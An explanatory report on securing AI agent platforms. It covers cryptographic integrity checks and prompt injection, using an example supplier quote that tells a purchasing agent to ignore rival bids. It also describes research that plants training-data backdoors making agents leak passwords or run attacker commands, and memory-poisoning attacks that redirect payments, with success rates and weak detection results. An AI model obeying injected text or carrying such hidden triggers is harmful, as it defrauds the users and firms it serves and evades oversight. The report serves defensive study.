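# Data integrity and secure communication on AI agent platforms

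## What has to be protected on an agent platform?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, a memory and permission to act over many steps. A chatbot asked about office chairs writes a reply, but an agent can also compare prices, place an order and pay the invoice. An agent platform is a service that trains, runs or distributes agents for many users. To be secure, it must protect the data agents rely on from unauthorized changes, and ensure that messages among agents, users and tools come from the parties they name and arrive unaltered. Language models add another difficulty, because even an unaltered message can divert the agent that reads it from its task.

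*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an agentic system into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part gives an attacker another way in, because text from tools, data sources and memory becomes part of the model's input.

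### What platforms do

Agents are trained through practice, and *Safactory* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) describes one such training cycle. A model attempts tasks in simulated phones, computers and robot settings, a database records every step of each attempt along with its score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Prime Intellect sells this kind of training as a service, built around "environments". Its *What is Lab* defines an environment as a set of tasks, a harness (the tools and sandboxes the model works with) and a rubric that scores the result. Customers can write their own environments or choose from a public hub, which holds more than 2,500 from the community, according to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*. A short configuration file specifies the environment for a training run by name, so a customer may well train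 on tasks and scoring code written by strangers.

Deployment means running the finished agent for real users. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is a large commercial example. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* lists a runtime, a sandbox for code that agents write, a "Memory Bank" that carries information from one session to the next, an identity for each agent, and a gateway that applies security policy to every tool call. Companies already rely on the memory. Google Cloud quotes an AT&T executive whose sales agents use facts from earlier conversations to resume them after a gap. Dey and Viradecha (2026) wrote in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that no major platform offered hosted, authenticated memory for each agent, which appears to conflict with Google's product.

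Dey and Viradecha studied Agentverse, a platform built around sharing. It hosts agents, keeps a mailbox for offline agents, and lets agents pay one another. Its public registry, where people list and find agents, had over 36,000 entries in early 2026. Such openness leaves the checking to whoever installs or contacts an agent. Rama, Mei and Zhang (2025) acknowledged in *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)* that their research platform's hub did not formally vet the agents people uploaded.

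### A purchasing agent and what it depends on

Take a company that runs a purchasing agent. The agent remembers past orders, uses a skill written by a stranger (a skill is a shareable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a task) and asks another firm's agent for quotes. Before it can buy a chair sensibly, it depends on a good deal of material:

- the training tasks and scores that shaped the model, and the model's weights, the numbers in which that training ends up;
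- the company's standing instructions, spending limits and list of approved suppliers, plus the passwords or keys that open the finance system;
- its memory of earlier orders, prices and late deliveries;
- the skill, and the descriptions and results that its tools return;
- the manager's requests and approvals;
- the quotes from the supplier's agent, and that agent's "agent card", a file stating its name, skills, address and login methods, which its owner can sign;
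- the logs from which an auditor would later reconstruct a purchase.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) divides an agent's communication into three types: with users, with other agents, and with the environment, meaning tools and data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources, such as a company's order database. A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another, so that a purchasing agent, for example, can find a supplier's agent and exchange tasks with it.

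The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attack on a similar agent. An organisation lets the agent approve procurement and write to vendors, gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. In the same guidance, the directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with letting a purchasing agent pay invoices.

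### Five properties

Security engineers separate several properties that everyday talk of "safe data" runs together.

| Property | Meaning | A failure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | No unauthorised party has changed the data | Someone edits the order history so that a €90 chair appears to have cost €190, and the agent accepts an inflated quote as normal |
| Authenticity | The data or message comes from the party it names | An impostor's agent sends a quote under the regular supplier's name |
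| Confidentiality | Only the intended parties can read it | A rival supplier reads the other bids and undercuts them by a euro |
| Freshness | The message is current, and no one is replaying an old one | Someone resends last month's genuine approval and the agent orders the chairs again |
| Provenance | A record exists of where the data came from and what people or programs did to it | The agent's memory holds a note that a supplier requires payment in advance, and nobody can tell whether a manager or the supplier's web page put it there |

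The properties can fail separately. The replayed approval is authentic and unaltered, but it is old. The note about advance payment may have kept its integrity, unchanged in memory since the day it arrived, but the company still has no grounds for acting on it. A message can also have all five properties and still be false, as when a genuine supplier lies about its stock.

### Hashes, codes, signatures and TLS

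A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the stranger's skill produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible in practice. If an engineer at the company reviews the skill and records its hash, the company can compute the hash again before each run and compare the two. A match proves that the file is the one the engineer reviewed, but not who wrote it. The check is useless if an attacker can also replace the recorded hash, as can happen when a download page shows both the file and its hash.

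A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a secret key *k* that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the message *m* and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. A valid tag proves that somebody who holds *k* made it for exactly this message. But the sender and receiver both hold *k*, so either could have produced the tag. If a supplier later denies having offered a price, an outside auditor cannot use the tag to decide who is right.

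Digital signatures deal with that dispute by using two keys. The supplier computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with a private key *sk* that it keeps secret, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) with the matching public key *pk*. A valid signature proves to anyone, including third parties, that the holder of the private key signed this exact message. It shows that the supplier signed it only if the private key has stayed private and the public key really belongs to the supplier. The usual evidence that the public key belongs to the supplier is a certificate, a file in which an authority the checker already trusts states whose key it is and signs that statement.

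Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, combines these pieces to protect a live connection. The server presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange, and the two ends agree on fresh secret keys. They then encrypt everything they send and protect it with authentication tags. An eavesdropper can see that two firms are talking, and roughly how much, but cannot read the quotes or alter them unnoticed. Ordinary TLS proves only the server's identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services.

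The directorate gives the purpose as non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS does not provide this for the messages themselves because, as with a MAC, both ends hold the same keys once the connection is open. A company that wants lasting evidence of a quote therefore needs the supplier to sign it. TLS also protects a message only while it travels over the connection. If the message waits in a mailbox like Agentverse's, the sender's connection ends at the mailbox, and only protection on the message itself can reveal whether someone changed it there.

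Replay needs separate protection because a copied message still carries a valid signature, and TLS does not detect an old message resent over a new connection. The common remedy is for the sender to include an expiry time and a single-use number in the message before signing it, and for the receiver to reject any number it has seen before. Provenance requires more record-keeping, because each party that handles a piece of data has to record what it did and ideally sign the record.

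### Prompt injection

Suppose all of this works, and the real supplier's agent sends a signed, fresh quote over mutual TLS. The delivery notes field contains a sentence telling the purchasing agent to list this supplier as preferred and disregard other bids. Every cryptographic check correctly passes, because the supplier did send those words. If the model follows them, the company has suffered a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. When the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in something the system will process, as here, the usual term is indirect prompt injection.

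The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with an older weakness, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the programmer send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command.

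A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. It estimates the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and that one sequence contains the company's instructions, the manager's request, the remembered orders and the supplier's quote. Developers can label the quote as data, and trainers can teach a model to rank the company's instructions above anything in the quote. Both measures make attacks harder, but David C objects that they impose a distinction the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks a complete fix may never come.

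David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf, as the attacker did in the directorate's procurement scenario. On this view, a designer should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's information, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the purchasing agent from doing its job, because it could not order anything after reading a quote. A person or a fixed program outside the model therefore has to control whether a quote leads to an order.

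The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, put prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few. The ranking is better evidence of how much these attacks worry practitioners than of how often they do damage.

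### Where attackers stand

The protections that matter depend on where the attacker starts. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a review that systematises 197 works on multi-agent systems, distinguishes four positions. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page that the purchasing agent reads. A user-level attacker works through an authorised user interface, like an employee who types requests the company never meant to allow. A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents, for instance the supplier's. An infrastructure attacker controls shared components: the coordinator that hands out tasks, the memory store, the message router, or the monitoring and defence systems.

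Signatures and TLS protect best against an outsider who wants to forge or alter messages. They protect much less against the other three. The employee has a valid login and the supplier's agent has valid keys, so their messages pass verification. Whoever runs the memory store can change an entry after it has arrived safely without being detected, unless the company keeps signatures or hashes somewhere that person cannot reach.

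An attacker's position alone does not determine what they can do. Yang and colleagues want a threat model to also state what the attacker can alter, how long the access lasts, and whose property is under threat. In such a model, someone tapping the line between the two firms would be an outsider who can also intercept messages. Yang and colleagues also criticise research that keeps these facts fixed for a whole run, since real systems create new agents, reroute messages, and grant or withdraw authority as they work.

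Practitioners refer to three of the problems in the purchasing example by their names in OWASP's separate list for agents, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, covers false entries in what the agent remembers or retrieves. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers the stranger's skill and any other outside component the agent loads. ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay.

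The evidence for these three risks is uneven. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), announcing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, wrote that its risks "are not theoretical". They named a case of memory poisoning (an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini) and a supply chain case (an exploit of an MCP tool for the code-hosting site GitHub), but none for inter-agent communication. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates that risk with an unnamed attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description and intercepts the instructions other agents send it.

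## Can an attacker corrupt what an agent learns in training?

In experiments, researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in language models, and in agents built on them, by controlling a small part of the training data. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting data that makes a model or agent misbehave after training on it or reading it later. Attackers usually want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The owner of a purchasing agent would soon notice if it leaked bank details with every order, but an agent that leaks them only when a supplier's page contains a certain phrase could pass every test the owner runs.

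### Who can write to the training data

An agent's model learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developer wants. For an agent, these include human demonstrations and traces, which are step-by-step recordings of what an agent saw and did. Developers produce many traces by running a strong "teacher" model on websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. Reinforcement learning in simulated environments often follows.

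| Training material | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or leave a comment |
| Demonstrations | The contractors and vendors who produce them, and anyone who uploads a public dataset |
| Traces | Whoever records them, plus whoever controls the websites and tools the recording agent uses |
| Feedback from simulated environments | Whoever writes the tasks, tools and scoring code, which may be a stranger on a public hub |

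Web text is the training data most exposed to attack. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, at about $60. The dataset links to the images instead of storing them, so an attacker can buy an expired domain that it links to and change what later users download.

An attacker could also plant text in website comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set, using simulations to avoid spamming real websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5%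 of the survivors passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall estimate of about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped pages without comments would have to try only about 6,300. Both totals may be too low, because Graf and colleagues could not see what protection the sites had against automated posting.

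### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

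The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean data.

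A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the arithmetic is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

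420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens, a share some 22 times larger. The attack still worked at least as well on the largest model. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

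Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into a training set rather than writing enough of them, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

The study leaves open whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. It also tested a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is easy to teach. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues trained the openly available Llama 3.1 8B to answer dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But that attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, and the team notes that its feasibility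 in practice is less well studied.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues studied harmful actions and whether a backdoor survives later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text containing poison. They then used fine-tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

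About 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training text, were poisoned. When test requests contained the trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type without any help from the attacker. A second trigger, made of rare characters and hidden in a message the agent had to read, worked on only 10.5% of requests even with 32 attempts. The clean training stages barely weakened either backdoor.

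With 250 documents, however, the attack failed in every run at every agent size. This does not directly contradict the 2025 result, because these documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, they totaled roughly 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the earlier study. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that run, the largest agent responded to the rare-character trigger on 1.4% of requests. Apparently, an attacker needs far more poisoned text to make an agent take a harmful action than to make a model produce gibberish.

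The constant-number rule also looks less certain here. With the rare-character trigger and 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% of the time in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and other runs with identical settings differed widely, so the comparison is only suggestive.

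The evidence on model size also conflicts. At 0.1% poison, Hu and colleagues found that success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf and colleagues used poison to make models prefer one brand over a rival, and found that fine-tuning removed more of that preference in larger models. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.1% poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. The kind of poison may explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers everyday questions but may not change a rule tied to an unusual trigger. Neither team trained a model close to the size of today's leading models.

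When attackers can reach the fine-tuning data, the absolute number of poisoned examples again seems to determine whether the attack works. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's passwords and keys once the system date reached 2026, while telling the user only about the legitimate work. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most attempts succeeded from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved even without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to detect.

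Neither 250 nor 750 is a universal threshold. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports about 91% success with 90 poisoned samples, using only input length as the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 3 to 50 poisoned examples and found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer of them than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The threshold depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training method, so a developer cannot treat any of these numbers as a safe limit.

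### Three ways into an agent's training

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how attackers could reach an agent's fine-tuning. The team, mostly from the software company ServiceNow and the Quebec research institute Mila, tried to make agents send users' private information to an attacker's server. They used two standard sets of tasks: τ-Bench, where an agent handles simulated customer service with tools, and WebArena, where it works on realistic copies of websites. Their attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent sends the data to the attacker's address.

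An attacker can pose as a data supplier and add poisoned traces to an agent's training data. On τ-Bench, adding 40 poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones had no effect, and adding 80 gave the attack a success rate of only 1%, but adding 100 raised it to 97.1%. On WebArena, where the clean set held 45,000 recorded steps, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned samples and reached 99.1% at 454, about 1% of the data. The triggers looked like routine text, such as a privacy notice. Random strings were much harder to teach. At a 5% poisoning rate on WebArena, a 100-token random trigger worked 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for ordinary prose of the same length.

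An attacker can publish a base model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer may then download it and fine-tune it on clean data. In one experiment, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. But malicious samples made up 50% and 25% of the starting models' earlier fine-tuning data, so the experiment does not show whether a lightly poisoned model would be as hard to clean.

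**A poisoned environment.** An attacker with no access to the dataset can instead tamper with a website or tool that the teacher agent uses. A prompt injection there makes the teacher send private data to the attacker. The recording includes this as a successful demonstration, and the student learns to copy it. For the purchasing agent, a supplier could hide a prompt injection on its product page and wait for the developer's teacher to browse the catalogue.

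Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the τ-Bench traces this way (200 samples) and 2.3% of the WebArena data (1,242). The WebArena traces had passed two checks by other models, one to label what the teacher was trying to do and one to discard poor recordings. The students obeyed the injected text 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 91.7% on WebArena. Some would have obeyed it anyway, because the trigger was the injection itself. Before the poisoned training, the same text worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena.

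Ordinary performance tests gave little sign of the poisoning. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of τ-Bench tasks before fine-tuning and 35.4% after training with 5% poisoned traces, so a developer would see a clear improvement. Clean training would have raised the score to 41.7%. Boisvert and colleagues describe poisoned models as matching clean ones, although this one scored 6.3 percentage points lower. A developer without a clean model for comparison could not notice that gap.

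### Hashes and signed manifests

A developer's most basic protection is to make sure that the data used in training is the data somebody approved. A manifest, a signed inventory of the dataset, does this in four steps:

1. When data arrives, the developer computes a hash of each file and lists it in the manifest with the file's name, source and date.
2. A person responsible for the dataset signs the manifest with a private key kept away from the machines that store the data.
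3. Before training, a program verifies the signature and recomputes every hash. It stops if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.
4. The developer stores the manifest's own hash with the finished model, so that an investigator can later establish which data produced it.

This would catch an employee who edits stored traces. It would also stop the expired-domain attack on datasets made of links if the list included a hash of each original image, because a replacement image would not match the hash.

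A manifest cannot catch poison that was already in a file when it was hashed. If *d* is the file as first hashed and *d*′ is the file about to enter training, the check tests only whether H(*d*′) = H(*d*). Suppose the developer hashed the recording after the teacher agent had encountered the supplier's hidden text. If nobody has changed the file since, the hashes match and the malicious demonstration goes into training. The signature shows that a known person approved the list, but that person may never have read the recording.

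### Source records and screening

Judging whether data was originally sound requires knowing where it came from. For web text, a useful record includes the address, the date, and whether the page's owner or a commenter wrote the text. For a trace, it includes the teacher model, the version of the environment, and every site and tool the teacher used. *Safactory* notes that many training systems keep such recordings only in memory or temporary files, which makes later audits difficult.

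Developers can use these records before training as well as after an incident. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page to find text that appeared between visits. These measures would not expose a trusted supplier who has turned malicious, but the records would let a developer find and remove everything that supplier had contributed.

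Screening means examining the content itself. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models (language models trained to flag unsafe material) on their poisoned datasets. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples flagged, followed by the share of clean samples flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail | Poisoned traces, τ-Bench | Poisoned traces, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena |
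|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

Most of these results are useless to a defender. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because of the addresses and card numbers that such work normally involves. AprielGuard did well in one case, finding 69.3% of the traces from the poisoned websites without a false alarm. But it would still leave more than 370 of those traces in the data, and the direct attack on WebArena began to work at 225. Boisvert and colleagues did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so it is unknown how well the attack would have worked after filtering.

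Pretraining text is even harder to screen. Hu and colleagues compared poison written as sample conversations with poison that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a software fix. With the file-path trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the conversations on 3.2%. The prose version was also less conspicuous. A filter for strange strings would miss a familiar file path, and when the trigger is the length of the input, there is no string to detect.

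A partial alternative is to have a model paraphrase web text before training, as some developers do. Graf and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false or slanted claims.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

A developer who did not train the model, or no longer has its training data, can only examine the trained model. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner designed to find backdoors without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised, which may include fragments of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests each for signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token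 counts. Finally, it produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write vulnerable code. It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model cannot use it, and it works best on fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a harder case, a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the poisoned model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only examine what the first one finds.

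Pallakonda and colleagues instead raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, and watched for malicious actions that occurred without any trigger. One poisoned agent took such actions on about 1.3% of ordinary requests. But an attacker can make them rarer with a round of reinforcement learning that penalises them, which reduced the rate to about 0.7%.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and flags tasks that strongly activate whatever changed. It caught every task containing the trigger, but it also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and all clean WebArena tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the examples of normal activity used to calibrate the method, which differed too much from the real tasks.

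### Retraining from a known-good copy

Once a developer finds poison, the most dependable repair is to use the source records to remove everything from the compromised supplier or site, then restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before training reached that data. The developer checks the checkpoint against a recorded hash to confirm that it is unchanged. Signatures serve the same purpose when a developer releases a model to others. Training then resumes on the remaining data. If the poison was in the web text and no earlier checkpoint exists, the developer has to pretrain the model from scratch, which is enormously expensive.

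Training a poisoned model further on clean data is cheaper, but the evidence that it works is weak. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. But in the WebArena test of a poisoned base model, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on the original dataset with every malicious sample removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. They also tried three rounds of reinforcement learning on a poisoned τ-Bench agent. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent only for finishing tasks and never included the trigger, so it never penalised the hidden behaviour.

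A "known-good" checkpoint may also contain a backdoor that nobody has found. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, whatever its training history. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this. A small classifier flags risky tool calls, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every malicious call in a test of about 10,000 and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious calls used the same command. Boisvert and colleagues tested two runtime guardrails against the poisoned-environment attack, which still succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and at least 84% of the time on WebArena.

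## Can an attacker corrupt what a deployed agent remembers?

An attacker can plant a false record in an agent's long-term memory without breaking into the company's systems, sometimes with a single email or web page that the agent reads. This attack, called memory poisoning, can start after the agent is already at work and, unlike training-data poisoning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models on the same simulated office work. Attacks using planted records succeeded 93% of the time against the most vulnerable model and 2% of the time against the least vulnerable.

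### From a supplier's email to a payment

Agent memory works in four steps. The agent, or a separate program monitoring it, writes a note during or after a task. The note goes into a store, where the system may later merge it with others. When a new task begins, the system retrieves the notes that look relevant, often by turning the request and each note into a list of numbers (an embedding) and picking the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's. The model then acts with those notes in its input.

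Suppose the purchasing agent reads an email saying that its regular supplier has a new bank account. The email is from a fraudster, but the agent notes the account number. Three weeks later, the manager asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice. The system retrieves the note because it concerns that supplier, and the agent pays the fraudster. By then the email is no longer in the model's input, and the note looks like anything else in the agent's memory.

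The fraud fails if any one step fails:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(followed | retrieved)

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three probabilities separately. When the attacker wanted a later action, such as uploading a file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the planted memories. A memory manager retrieved such memories for 94% of related requests, and the model then followed them 60% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of just under 4%. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the rates were 88.5%, 95% and 80%, which give about 67%. Nearly all of the difference came from how often each model stored the planted memories.

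Text can get written into memory in several ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four:

- the text contains an explicit command to remember something;
- the agent has standing instructions to save whatever seems useful;
- the system condenses a long session into a summary when the model's input fills up;
- the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

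The fraudster's email needs no command. A supplier's bank details are exactly what a purchasing agent should save.

### When genuine memories crowd out false ones

In 2025, Shen Dong and colleagues introduced MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), an early attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks a series of questions carrying an extra instruction, for example to treat one patient's records as another's. The instruction gets shorter with each question, so the notes the agent saves end up brief and plausible. Dong's team reported storing the false record in over 95% of attempts and, on most datasets, succeeding with the attack in over 70%.

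Those tests mostly began with little else in memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, trying 50 wordings on one pair of patients. With an empty memory, GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong patient's data 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 53% of the time. When the memory held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to between 6% and 7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama.

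The agent retrieved only three records per question, and with GPT-4o-mini most of them were genuine. With Llama, it accepted the false records but followed the correct examples retrieved with them. Raising the limit to ten records brought the attack's success rate back up to 38% and 27%.

Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way, but that is a large extrapolation from six records. Their agent also chose records by counting how many characters differed from the question. Many assistants compare meanings instead, and an attacker can word a false record to match the questions users are likely to ask.

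Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, ran a similar attack against a store of 20 legitimate memories, and it succeeded 65.3% of the time. But the agent retrieved up to 20 records at once, almost the whole store, so the legitimate memories could do little to crowd out the attacker's.

A larger test supports a weaker version of the effect. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems on long sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The planted text achieved the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 25% to 60% of runs, depending on the system. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the range was 0% to 45%. A well-used memory gives some protection, but not enough for a company to rely on.

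### What makes a false record effective

An agent retrieves a false memory far more often when a query relates to it. Pulipaka and colleagues hid text in 700 pairings of documents and attack goals, then tested 400 of the goals in new conversations where only memory could carry the attack forward. For goals that concerned the assistant's opinions or manner, the memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90% to 95% of related queries and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. For goals that required an action, it did so for 94% to 98% of related queries and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. A purchasing agent with a false bank account in its memory is therefore much more likely to retrieve it when paying an invoice than when comparing chairs.

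The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on live assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. Because the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked, the results show that the problem exists in real products, but not how common it is.

An attack's success also depends on the form of the poisoned record. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built from ten models on 1,227 cases, once with a clean memory and once with a poisoned one. Without defences, the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended answer in 54.7% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, a single openly false record worked 45% of the time. A falsehood split across several innocent-looking records worked 52% of the time, even though the system had to retrieve the pieces together. Records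 that stayed harmless until a particular situation arose, such as preparing the month-end report, worked 77% of the time.

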